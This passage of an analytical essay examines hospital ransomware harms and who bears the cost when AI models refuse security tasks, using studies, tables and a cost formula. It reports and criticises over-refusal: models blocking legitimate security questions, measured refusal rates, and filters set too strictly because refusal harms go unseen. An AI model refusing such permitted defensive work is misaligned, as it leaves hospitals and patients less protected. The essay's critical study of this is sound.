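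Defenses built with restricted AI models can divert attackers to other targets or protect many users at once. If a bank uses Mythos to find and close weaknesses in its internet-facing systems, an attacker who scans them will find nothing and can move on to another target. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, attackers can use that flaw only against people who have not updated.

Monitoring hosted models is partly like Lojack, the hidden car tracker. An attacker cannot tell whether the developer has noticed a particular account, and one discovered account can lead investigators to other victims. But attackers know in advance which models developers monitor and can choose one that nobody monitors. In this respect, monitoring is more like a visible car lock, and it pushes attackers toward open-weight models.

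Displacement is also far from inevitable. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects and found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, nearby places also became safer. Most of those projects concerned physical places, where a burglar has to travel to find another target. Online attackers can switch targets without traveling, so displacement may be more common in cybercrime.

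### How ransomware groups choose their victims

Leaked chats from The Gentlemen show how the group chose its targets. According to KELA, one member told another to concentrate on richer countries and Latin America and to avoid places like India and Africa. The same member said a utility with $20 million in revenue could be a better target than a manufacturer with $200 million if stopping the utility's work would create more pressure. Besides revenue and pressure, the group considered how valuable the data was and how likely it was to gain full control of the network.

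By this reasoning, a small hospital is a more attractive target than its budget alone would make it, because it cannot stop work for long. Attackers can also use its records to increase the pressure. KELA found a screenshot of an extortion message that used sensitive medical information and threatened to contact the people affected.

But attackers often start with whatever they can get into. The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, seem to have obtained some of their targets from a broker who sells access to networks. The group then judged whether each was worth attacking. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes how a partner of another ransomware group, Rhysida, scanned hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one flaw without a confirmed success. The attacker succeeded instead with leaked passwords and a single unpatched program.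 A search like this can reach an organization that nobody chose to target, and installing one patch can be enough to remove the organization from it.

Small organizations already suffer a lot of ransomware. Verizon's 2025 breach report found it in 88% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, compared with 39% at larger organizations. These percentages are shares of each group's breaches, and large organizations also suffer many breaches of other kinds, such as espionage and staff errors, so the difference doesn't show that attackers moved from one group to the other.

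There is no good direct evidence that stronger defenses at large companies lead ransomware groups to attack smaller ones instead. The Gentlemen's chats make it plausible, since the group weighed how easily it could take control of a network. But total attacks are also growing. KELA counted 3,349 publicly named victims between January 1 and May 13, 2026, about 14.5% more than in the same period of 2025. This growth could explain a rise in attacks on small organizations even if no large company had become harder to attack.

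AI may also weaken displacement in its usual form, which depends on attackers having limited time. A group that can handle only ten intrusions a month has to choose its targets, so if a bank is well defended, the group may attack a hospital instead. A group whose AI agents can work on dozens of targets at once would attack the hospital whether or not the bank had improved its defenses, so restricting the bank's access to a model would not protect the hospital.

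## Where the harm from hospital ransomware falls

When ransomware shuts down a hospital's computers, much of the harm falls on patients, who had no say in how the hospital protected itself. Researchers have estimated some of this harm by studying attacks on US healthcare. Most of those attacks took place between 2016 and 2021, before AI chatbots were in wide use, so the results show the harm done when defenses fail, whatever the reason.

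### Attacks by year and type of provider

Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, counted 374 ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021. The yearly number rose from 43 to 91. They started with a security company's records and federal breach reports, then searched news stories and public notices to learn which breaches involved ransomware and what the attacks had disrupted.

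About 58% of the attacks affected clinics, 22% affected hospitals and 12% affected dental practices. Some attacks affected several kinds of provider. The country has far more clinics than hospitals, so a typical clinic probably ran a much lower risk than a typical hospital. Small practices are also the most likely to be missing from the data, because the government publishes only breaches that affect at least 500 people.

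At least 44% of the ransomware attacks that Neprash and colleagues studied disrupted care. Where the length of the disruption was known, it averaged about 16 days. Only about a fifth of the victims reportedly restored their data from backups.

Counts for later years differ. The table combines federal breach reports, analyzed in *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025), with figures from the security firm Emsisoft, as given by Becker's Hospital Review.

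| Year | Federal breach reports involving ransomware | Disclosed attacks on health systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | – |
| 2017 | 58 | – |
| 2018 | 37 | – |
| 2019 | 72 | – |
| 2020 | 203 | – |
| 2021 | 222 | 27 |
| 2022 | 204 | 25 |
| 2023 | 165 | 46 |
| 2024 | 61 (to October) | 85 |

The fall in breach reports to 61 is probably misleading. Jiang and colleagues identified ransomware from investigators' descriptions of closed cases, but for open cases, mostly from 2023 and 2024, they had to search the web, so they probably missed some recent attacks. Their figure for 2021 is more than twice that of Neprash and colleagues, partly because they included health insurers and the companies that process claims. One attack on a shared supplier can also lead many of its customers to file separate reports.

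Sources also disagree about the 2025 figures. The American Hospital Association (2026) reports that the FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in healthcare. TechTarget's *FBI IC3* cites the same FBI report but gives 278 ransomware attacks and 182 breaches. Since 278 and 182 add up to 460, the association probably mistook the total for the ransomware figure.

Comparitech's *2025 ransomware roundup healthcare*, which probably covers more than one country, lists 445 attacks on care providers in 2025, up from 437 in 2024. Attacks rose by half in the last quarter of 2025, but one quarter of data is too little to show that AI caused the increase.

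### Which hospitals attackers got into

*Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) found that small rural hospitals were uncommon among the victims. It compared 163 general hospitals attacked between 2016 and 2021 with 4,368 that were not. Small rural hospitals should have been common if attackers mainly succeeded against the weakest defenders.

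| | Attacked | Not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Average net operating revenue | $361 million | $222 million |
| Made a profit | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| Rural | 26.4% | 48.9% |
| Critical access hospital | 6.1% | 30.5% |
| Comprehensive electronic records | 72.9% | 74.4% |

These percentages imply that attackers got into about 0.7% of the small, remote critical access hospitals and 4.8% of the others. McGlave and colleagues suggest that criminals may choose hospitals that can pay a larger ransom. Large hospitals also have more staff to deceive and more computers to break into.

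This is strong evidence that small hospitals suffered fewer successful attacks in those years, but weaker evidence about how well they were defended. The data don't include failed attacks, so a well-defended hospital with many attackers may look the same as a poorly defended one with few. The study's technology measures mostly cover electronic records, and a hospital with excellent records can still have poor security. The pattern may also change if AI makes attacks so cheap that small hospitals become worth targeting.

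### Deaths among patients already in the hospital

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best evidence on harm to patients. It links hospital ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

One study of hospital ransomware attacks measured lost care by comparing each attacked hospital's weekly number of patients with those at hospitals elsewhere in the same state. The comparison excluded nearby hospitals, which may receive patients the attacked hospital turns away. The number of patients at attacked hospitals fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

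Deaths are harder to compare because a hospital under attack sends ambulances elsewhere, so the people it admits that week may be healthier or sicker than usual. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. These patients tend to be sicker than those who went home in the previous five weeks, because sicker people stay longer. To adjust for this, the researchers measured the same difference at hospitals not under attack and subtracted it. The remaining increase is their estimate of the attack's effect.

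The next table gives the estimates in the supplement by Neprash and colleagues, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Comparison hospitals | Usual death rate | Increase, in percentage points | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals elsewhere in the state | 3.74% | 1.27 | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| Hospitals attacked at least five weeks later | 3.64% | 1.40 | 0.5 to 2.3 |
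| Similar hospitals, leaving out two very large attacks | 3.79% | 1.15 | 0.0 to 2.3 |

The main estimates are 13 or 14 extra deaths for every 1,000 Medicare patients in the hospital when an attack starts, an increase of 34% to 38%. The finding that deaths rise seems fairly secure, because two quite different comparison groups produce similar estimates. The size of the increase is much less certain, and could be a third of the main estimate or well above it.

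An earlier version by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay is a further reason for caution. It compared attacked hospitals with a broader group in the same state and found a smaller increase of 0.77 points, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It also found no increase in deaths within 30 days. Some patients who would have died soon after leaving the hospital may have died there instead, for example because the attack delayed their discharge. Alternatively, the effect may have been too small to detect among the other deaths in that period.

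The earlier version found larger effects in the most severe attacks, those that led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay scheduled care. In these attacks, the death rate rose by 1.28 to 1.87 percentage points overall and by about 2.2 points among Black patients. McGlave and colleagues connect this to other research showing that Black patients fare worse when hospitals are under strain.

SecureWorld (June 2024) reported an estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate predates the final results and excludes patients with other insurance or none. A study of the WannaCry attack found no increase in deaths, but Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* that the attack lasted less than a day.

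Death counts also leave out many injuries. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 316 kinds of harm from 59 studies and from Reddit posts. The patients at risk included people with strokes, cardiac arrests and major injuries, for whom a delay of minutes matters, and people with cancer or diabetes, whose care depends heavily on working computers. The catalog can help a hospital prepare, but it doesn't show how often each harm happens, and more than half of its entries come from Reddit.

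### What an attack costs the hospital and its staff

McGlave and colleagues estimated that a ransomware attack costs an average hospital about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66% of its annual total. Imaging had the largest loss, with outpatient revenue falling 44% in the first week. The estimate excludes spending on investigators, lawyers and new equipment, so the full cost is higher. Many hospitals earn only a few percent more than they spend, so the lost revenue alone could take a large part of a year's profit.

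Ransomware also harms hospital staff. Johnson Memorial Health, a hospital in Franklin, Indiana, had just come through a wave of COVID-19 patients when its chief executive got a 3 a.m. call about a cyberattack on October 1, 2021. Its small IT team then spent months on the recovery, according to KFF Health News' *What One Hospital’s Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients*. In the survey for Sophos' *State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025*, 24% of healthcare IT teams reported absences due to stress or mental health problems after an attack, and 19% had their leaders replaced.

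### Hospitals near the attack

In May 2021, ransomware disrupted four San Diego hospitals for four weeks. Together, they handled about a quarter of the region's hospital patients. Dameff and colleagues studied the emergency departments of two nearby hospitals with a different owner, comparing the weeks of the attack with the four weeks before and the four weeks after. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) covers cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals.

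| At the two nearby hospitals | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time to a brain scan for suspected stroke | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
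| Survived a cardiac arrest outside the hospital with good brain function | 4 of 10 | 1 of 22 | 5 of 12 |

The attack almost certainly caused most of the 35% rise in ambulance arrivals, because the rise largely disappeared once the other hospitals recovered. Some of the increase in total visits may have had another cause, because visits stayed well above their earlier level. Neither study compared San Diego with a city that had no attack. Stroke patients waited no longer for a scan, so the staff kept up with at least some of the most urgent work.

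The cardiac arrest figures are alarming but cover very few patients. If the survival rate had stayed at its level before the attack, about nine of the 22 patients would have recovered well, but only one did. Pham and colleagues suspect that longer ambulance journeys or crowded hospitals contributed. However, they lacked complete data on travel times and on whether bystanders had attempted resuscitation, so they could not rule out that these patients were harder to save.

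*Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) gives some support to the findings on crowding. It examined eight attacks that disrupted 15 California hospitals. Emergency visits and admissions at those hospitals fell by more than 8% in the first week and more than 16% in the second, according to Healthcare Dive. Emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose for up to four weeks, but their admissions did not change significantly, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2024).

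In the national Medicare data, nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and Neprash and colleagues found no increase in deaths at those hospitals. Their estimate for the single nearest hospital is too imprecise to rule out an increase of almost one percentage point in the death rate. For all hospitals in the surrounding region, the data rule out an average increase of more than about 0.4 points. The San Diego attack may have been unusually harmful because it disabled so much of one county's hospital capacity for a month.

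### Rural hospitals and travel distance

Sending patients elsewhere works only if another hospital is within reach. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2024) uses Medicare claims to compare attacks on rural and urban hospitals. The table shows how far patient numbers fell in the first week.

| | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient admissions | −14.7% | −16.9% |
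| Outpatient visits | −35.3% | −22.0% |
| Emergency visits | −10.0% | −19.3% |

Emergency visits may have fallen less at rural hospitals because patients had no other hospital nearby. The nearest unaffected hospital was typically more than 30 minutes from an attacked rural hospital but less than 10 minutes from an attacked urban one, according to NIHCM's *How Do Ransomware Attacks Impact Rural Hospitals?*. The American Hospital Association wrote in a 2026 letter to three senators, *AHA Support for Senate Rural Hospital Cybersecurity Enhancement Act*, that a rural hospital may be well over a hundred miles from the next one.

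The University of Minnesota Rural Health Research Center's *Understanding the Rise of Ransomware Attacks on Rural Hospitals* covers 43 rural hospitals. It reports that 84% of the attacks on them disrupted operations and 33% led to ambulance diversion. Only nine of the 43 were critical access hospitals, too few to say much about the smallest hospitals.

Longer journeys probably make an attack more dangerous for rural patients, but nobody has measured by how much. Neprash told NIHCM that the consequences of traveling "dramatically longer distances" were still a big open question. The size of this effect matters for judging who bears the most risk, because an urban hospital was about 2.5 times as likely as a rural one to suffer a successful attack between 2016 and 2021. The average rural hospital would have faced more expected harm than the average urban one only if each attack there did more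 than about 2.5 times as much damage.

Better evidence will take time. McDill (2026) reports in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* that Neprash's team has received $2.4 million to study ransomware's long-term effects on rural hospitals and on safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients who cannot pay. The team will also survey physicians about what helped their hospitals keep working.

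### Change Healthcare

A hospital can also lose income because of an attack on another company. Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes bills from hospitals and doctors to insurers. In February 2024, ransomware shut down its systems, and many providers had no way to get paid.

Jiang and colleagues put the cost of the response at $2.4 billion. The American Hospital Association says 190 million people had their records exposed, out of 259 million in all the healthcare hacks reported to the government that year.

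Surveys suggest the loss of income was widespread. In March 2024 the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals, and 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. In an informal survey by the American Medical Association that spring, 80% of medical practices said they had lost revenue from unpaid claims, and 55% said owners had used personal money to cover expenses. Both associations were lobbying for relief, and practices in trouble had more reason to answer, so the true shares were probably lower.

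Much of this income arrived late, and some never arrived because practices missed insurers' deadlines or could not reconstruct their bills. Even a delay can ruin a small practice. One that spends $100,000 a month and has $75,000 in the bank runs out of money in just over three weeks, even if insurers eventually pay every claim. A large hospital system can usually borrow until payments resume. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion without interest. The loans helped with the delay, but providers still bore the cost of the extra staff time and the claims they never recovered.

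UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the intruders had used a stolen password on a remote access system that lacked multi-factor authentication. One of the largest companies in the United States had omitted a basic protection that any AI model would readily explain. The small practices that lost income could not have prevented the attack even with an unrestricted AI model, because the weakness was in a supplier's system.

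Attacks on suppliers can also harm patients directly. Straw and colleagues cite reports that a 2024 attack on a British laboratory company led to 170 cases of patient harm, including one confirmed death, after hospitals had to cancel transfusions and operations.

### A hospital closure in Illinois

St. Margaret's Health, a rural hospital in Spring Valley, Illinois, closed in June 2023 and partly blamed a ransomware attack from early 2021. Eaton (2024) reports that the attack left it unable to bill Medicare, Medicaid and other insurers for months. A hospital that can't bill insurers still has to pay its staff and suppliers, so it uses up its savings or borrows.

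The attack was one of several causes of the closure. The hospital's leaders also blamed the COVID-19 pandemic and a shortage of staff. St. Margaret's had taken over a second hospital in nearby Peru, Illinois, which it closed a few months before the one in Spring Valley. More than two years passed between the attack and the final closure, so the attack probably weakened a hospital that was already struggling. It's impossible to tell from this one case whether St. Margaret's would have survived without the attack.

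Patients in Spring Valley had to travel elsewhere for care, and the hospital's employees lost their jobs. The Medicare studies would miss this kind of harm because they follow hospitals for only a few weeks after an attack. Neprash and colleagues noted in 2022 that some small practices have also closed rather than try to restore their systems. A practice that closes drops out of later surveys, which may make the lasting damage look smaller than it is.

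### Whether AI refusals contributed

AI refusals almost certainly played no part in the attacks of 2016 to 2021, including those in San Diego and Illinois, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. For more recent attacks, how the intruders got in shows which defensive work might have stopped them.

Healthcare providers in the Sophos survey most often named exploited software flaws as the cause of attacks (33%), followed by malicious emails (22%) and stolen login details (18%). Stolen login details had accounted for 34% a year earlier, so the order can change quickly. The table compares these routes with Anthropic's published rules for Claude Fable 5. It also includes attacks through suppliers, which are not a separate category among Sophos' three leading causes.

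| Way in | What could have stopped it | Would a model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw with an available patch | Finding the affected system and installing the patch | Yes with patching; often not with scanning from the internet; no with writing an exploit |
| Flaw nobody had reported | Separating systems, watching for odd behavior | Yes, apart from false positives |
| Malicious email | Filtering, staff training, examining the attachment | Yes, but the attacker's code may trigger a block |
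| Stolen login details | Multi-factor authentication, closing old accounts | Yes |
| Attack through a supplier | Limiting the supplier's access, keeping a second way to bill | Yes, but the hospital can't repair the supplier's systems |

AI restrictions are a poor explanation for breaches that start with stolen passwords. They are also a poor explanation for missed patches, since a hospital rarely needs to see an exploit before it installs an update. Blocks on scanning could leave a hospital unaware of an exposed server, but ordinary scanners can find one without a language model, and the US government's cybersecurity agency offers free scans.

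These rules describe what Anthropic intends to allow, but models do not always follow them. In the college competition, models from 2024 refused security configuration questions more often than any other kind, although the refusal counts for single tasks were unreliable. A hospital refused this way could usually find the same instructions in the product's manual, but it would take some extra time.

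Refusals could do more damage after an intruder gets in. Neprash and colleagues note that ransomware groups often have access for weeks or months before they lock the files. If a staff member noticed a strange script during that time and a model refused to explain it, the hospital could miss its last good chance to prevent the attack.

A refusal makes no difference if nobody has noticed the script. Sophos found that 42% of healthcare victims blamed a lack of people or capacity, meaning too few security staff were watching their systems when the attack came. A refusal could still matter at an understaffed hospital if a monitoring product detected the script automatically and passed it to a restricted model, because a block might then prevent the only review the script would get.

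A refusal could also lengthen the recovery. Attacked hospitals usually treat fewer patients for two or three weeks, so an extra day of recovery could send more people elsewhere. None of the Medicare studies separates time spent investigating from time spent rebuilding machines, and only the investigation would depend much on whether a model will read malicious code.

None of these studies or surveys traces a hospital attack to an AI refusal, but none looked for such a connection. Its absence is only weak evidence that refusals are harmless, because a refusal would probably not appear in the records the researchers used. Federal breach reports don't have a required field even for ransomware, and Jiang and colleagues want the government to add one. Hugging Face's refusals became public because the company chose to describe them. To report a similar case, a hospital would have to save the refused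 request, work out whether an answer would have changed anything, and admit that it had relied on a chatbot during an emergency.

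## Calculating who pays

No records connect breaches to AI refusals, so estimating what refusals cost requires assumptions about each step between a refusal and a breach. Economists who study taxes have worked out how to tell who ends up bearing such a cost.

### Cost incidence

The person who legally owes a tax can often pass the cost to someone else. US law splits the payroll tax equally between employers and employees, but *The Distribution of Tax Burdens* (Metcalf and Fullerton, 2002) reports the standard view that employees also bear the employers' half, through lower wages.

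In the simplest model, the split depends on how easily each side of a market can switch to something else. Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage change in the amount people buy or sell when the price rises by 1%. Benzarti (2024), in *Tax Incidence Anomalies*, gives the formula for a small tax *t* on a product with pre-tax price *p*:

dp/dt = εD / (εS − εD)

Here εD is the elasticity of demand, which is negative, and εS is the elasticity of supply. Suppose buyers have few alternatives, so εD is −0.5, while εS is 1.5. The formula gives −0.25, so for each dollar of tax, sellers receive 25 cents less and buyers pay 75 cents more, whether the law taxes buyers or sellers.

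As with a tax, who bears the burden of a refusal depends largely on who can switch to an alternative, although nobody collects money from a refusal. When a hosted model refuses, a bank can turn to its own open-weight model, and so can a competent attacker. A small hospital has fewer alternatives, and its patients have fewer still if the next hospital is far away. The burden therefore tends to fall on the hospital and its patients, even though the restriction applies to everyone who uses the model.

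Benzarti warns that real taxes often depart from the simple model. When France cut the tax on restaurant meals, the government intended owners, workers and customers to benefit equally, but customers received only about 13% of the benefit and owners about 55%. Prices mostly rise when sales taxes go up but mostly don't fall when the taxes are cut. Loosening AI restrictions might likewise fail to help the people the restrictions hurt. For example, a hospital that gave up on AI after several refusals may never learn that a newer model would answer.

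### A formula for the yearly cost

The following formula gives an organization's expected yearly cost from AI restrictions, compared with having no restrictions:

N = c + L × (d − a + s)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Net yearly cost; a negative number is a gain |
| c | Spending on access applications and workarounds |
| L | The organization's loss from a breach |
| d | Breach probability added by work left undone |
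| a | Breach probability removed because restrictions hinder attackers |
| s | Breach probability added by displacement |

The added probability d has four parts:

d = n × r × (1 − w) × e

An organization would use AI for n security tasks a year, and models or filters block a share r of them. The organization completes a share w of the blocked tasks some other way. Each task it never completes raises its yearly chance of a breach by e.

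The count n should include requests that security products and outside firms make on the organization's behalf. It should also include tasks that people no longer bring to a model because they expect a refusal. Otherwise, a hospital that had given up asking would seem to bear no cost. The formula is too simple in treating each lost task as a separate risk, since ten blocked questions about one server probably add less than ten times the risk of one blocked question.

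### A hospital and a bank

This example uses invented numbers, although the refusal rate is close to the 12.2% that Campbell and colleagues measured.

| | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted tasks (n) | 200 | 20,000 |
| Share blocked (r) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Share of blocked tasks recovered (w) | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Tasks left undone | 18 | 48 |
| Added risk per lost task (e) | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
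| Added breach probability (d) | 0.0036 | 0.00048 |
| Loss from a breach (L) | $10 million | $500 million |
| **Yearly cost of blocked work (L × d)** | **$36,000** | **$240,000** |
| Security budget | $200,000 | $500 million |
| Cost as a share of budget | 18% | 0.048% |

The bank loses more money, but the hospital loses about 375 times as large a share of its budget. Most of that difference comes from w. If the bank, like the hospital, recovered only a quarter of its blocked tasks, it would lose $9 million a year, or 1.8% of its budget, and the hospital's share would be only ten times the bank's.

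The bank can recover more work partly because it has more to gain. Raising w from 0.25 to 0.98 saves the bank almost $8.8 million a year, far more than the $300,000 price of a server to run an open-weight model. The same improvement would save the hospital about $35,000 a year. The server would take more than eight years to pay for itself even if it needed no staff, so a well-run hospital might reasonably decide to leave the work undone.

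An access tier is better value for the hospital. Applying would cost $600 if it took ten hours of staff time at $60 an hour. The hospital would recover that if access reduced its $36,000 loss by 1.7%.

These figures leave out the protection that restrictions provide. If c is zero, the hospital gains overall once a − s exceeds 0.0036, which means that for every 278 such hospitals, restrictions would have to prevent at least one more breach each year than they displace. This threshold does not depend on L, because L multiplies every probability. For the bank, the threshold is 0.00048.

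Displaced attacks can change who pays. If restrictions lower the hospital's breach probability by 0.004 and displace no attacks, the hospital gains $4,000 a year. If attackers who gave up on banks then raise that probability back up by 0.001, the hospital has a net loss of $6,000 a year.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one of the hospital's values at a time and keeps the others as they were.

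| Change | Yearly cost of blocked work | Hospital gains if a − s exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $36,000 | 0.0036 |
| It recovers no blocked tasks (w = 0) | $48,000 | 0.0048 |
| It recovers as many as the bank (w = 0.98) | $960 | 0.0001 |
| Models block 2% of tasks (r = 0.02) | $6,000 | 0.0006 |
| Models block 19.5%, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did (r = 0.195) | $58,500 | 0.0059 |
| It brings 1,000 tasks to AI (n = 1,000) | $180,000 | 0.018 |
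| It never uses AI for security (n = 0) | $0 | 0 |

When n is zero, refusals do the hospital no harm and only a and s matter. It gains from the restrictions if they prevent more attacks on it than they displace toward it. Many small hospitals are probably close to this position now, which is the strongest argument that restrictions protect them. This will change as they adopt AI. A hospital that used AI for 1,000 tasks might be much better defended than before, but refusals would then reduce the benefit by more.

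A small n is less reassuring if the tasks are emergencies. Suppose the hospital asks a model for help only five times a year, always about a possible intrusion, and each lost task adds 0.008 to its breach probability. Then d is again 0.0036 and the cost is again $36,000. A developer would reduce the hospital's cost more by answering those five requests than by lowering its average refusal rate.

### Which values have evidence behind them

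The refusal rate r comes from a measurement, but of students using 2024 models. The values of n and e are guesses, and w is mostly a guess. In Campbell and colleagues' rewording experiment, about 37% of the refusals disappeared. At that rate, the hospital's cost would be about $30,000. But the rewording removed only claims of authorization, so the result is weak evidence for the case of a help desk worker with a log full of attack commands.

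The data on L are much better. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents.

| Organization's yearly revenue | Median loss | Loss exceeded in 5% of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |
| Over $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266 million |

Both values of L in the example are therefore extreme losses. Insurance claims also suggest this. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 0.7% of claims from organizations with revenue under $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies.

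But the median understates the expected cost, which has to include rare disasters. If losses in each group follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), Cyentia's figures imply an average loss of about $2.5 million in the hospital's group and $150 million in the bank's. Blocked work would then cost the hospital $9,000 a year (4.5% of its budget) and the bank $72,000 (0.014%). As a share of budget, the hospital's cost would still be more than 300 times the bank's. These figures may be somewhat low, because the same method slightly underestimates the average that Cyentia reports for all organizations.

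The breach probabilities are harder to judge. Cyentia estimates the yearly chance of at least one incident at 9.1% for a typical healthcare organization and 6.8% for a financial one. If 9.1% is right, refusals raise the hospital's risk by about a twenty-fifth. For the hospital to gain, restrictions would have to prevent about one incident in 25, after subtracting displacement.

But Cyentia calls these upper-bound estimates because they cover only organizations already in its incident database. Critical access hospitals had successful ransomware attacks at a rate of only about 0.12% a year between 2016 and 2021. The example's d is three times that, which would mean refusals add more risk than all ransomware did in those years. Ransomware has grown since then, and other kinds of breach count too, but e is probably still too high. The $36,000 is better read as a high estimate than a typical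 one.

The assumption that a lost task adds more risk at a smaller organization may also be wrong. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, found that very small firms had relatively high security scores and mid-sized firms scored lower.

Both *a* and *s* are guesses. Open-weight models limit how large *a* can be, since attackers can use them instead. Cyentia offers a hint about *s*. Since 2008, the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for firms with revenue under $100 million and has fallen for those over $100 billion. Displacement would produce this pattern, but the trend began long before AI restrictions, and Cyentia suggests other causes, such as small firms moving their business online faster than they could protect it.

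### Three meanings of "unfair burden"

People who call the restrictions unfair may mean that one group loses more money, loses a larger share of what it has, or passes more harm to other people. In the example, each of these is true of a different group.

The bank bears the larger burden in dollars. In real incidents, large organizations also account for about half the cost of cyber insurance claims, though they file very few of them, according to Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs*.

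The hospital bears far more relative to its means. The pattern is milder in the same insurance data. The percentages imply that an average claim from a large company costs about 51 times as much as one from a smaller organization, but the average large company has about 116 times the revenue. Smaller organizations therefore lose more than twice as much per claim relative to revenue. Economists call a tax regressive if it takes a larger share from people with less, and the refusals in the example are very regressive in this sense.

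As a share of budget, refusals alone would burden the hospital more than the bank, but the restrictions as a whole might help it more. If a − s is 0.005 for both organizations, for example, the hospital would gain $14,000 a year, or 7% of its budget, while the bank would gain about $2.3 million, or less than 0.5% of its budget.

The formula leaves out harm to third parties because L includes only the organization's own losses. Neprash and colleagues' main estimate of the rise in deaths implies about one extra death for every five ransomware attacks on a hospital with 15 Medicare patients in its beds. If every added breach were a ransomware attack, a d of 0.0036 would mean about one extra death a year across the nearly 1,400 critical access hospitals. The true number is probably much lower, since d is probably too high and many breaches do not involve ransomware. But even one death would matter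 more than the hospital's $36,000, and the hospital's security budget would not account for it.

A breach at the bank could expose the records of millions of customers but would rarely endanger anyone's life. Deciding which organization passes on more harm requires weighing stolen records against deaths, a judgment that can't be reduced to a formula.

### Why AI companies do not pay for these losses

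Anderson and Schneier (2005) argue in *Economics of Information Security* that many systems fail because the people who could protect them do not bear the cost of failure. In Britain and the Netherlands, for example, weak regulation let banks pass the cost of cash machine fraud to their customers, so the banks had too little reason to secure the machines.

An AI company is in a similar position with refusals. It decides how strict its filters are, but the hospital and its patients suffer any breach that follows. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability for most claims to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a hospital that paid $1,000 a year could recover at most $1,000 of a $10 million loss. The terms also exclude liability for lost revenue, lost data and "costs of procurement of substitute goods or services", which seems to include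 the price of a workaround. OpenAI's services agreement from May 2025 has a similar cap, with exceptions that include gross negligence and willful misconduct.

Such terms are common in software contracts, and a company that charges $1,000 could hardly insure a hospital against a $10 million breach. But they give the company little financial reason to reduce over-refusals beyond keeping its customers. A bank that spends millions can threaten to leave, while a hospital with two users has little influence.

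When a model helps an attacker, the company that made it suffers some of the harm, because investigators may trace the attack to the model, which would damage the company's reputation. If a refusal contributes to a breach, probably no one will find out. Even a company that cares about both kinds of harm will therefore see much more of the harm from helping attackers than from refusing defenders, and may set its filters too strictly as a result.

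### Moving the cost through liability

A law that made AI companies pay for harm could correct this imbalance or make it worse, depending on which harms it covered. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, the US AI LEAD bill would require developers whose systems cause harm to prove that they used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. If courts used such a law to hold developers liable only for helping attackers, developers would have a new reason to refuse ambiguous requests, and defenders would bear more of the cost.

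If the law also covered wrongful refusals, a hospital would have to prove that an answer would have prevented the breach. That would be very difficult, since only one lost task in 5,000 leads to a breach when e is 0.0002. If hospitals could prove their cases, the developer would owe an average of $36,000 a year per hospital, or about $50 million for all critical access hospitals. It could respond by refusing less, but it could also raise its prices or stop serving hospitals. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) similarly warns that strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless, can raise the cost of insurance and hurt the people it is meant to protect.

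A service guarantee might avoid the problem of proof. A developer could promise verified hospitals that a person will review any blocked request within an hour, and pay them a fixed sum if the review is late. The hospital would need to show only that the deadline was missed. This would give the developer a reason to fix urgent refusals, which it can do far more cheaply than a hospital can work around them.

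### Moving the cost through insurance

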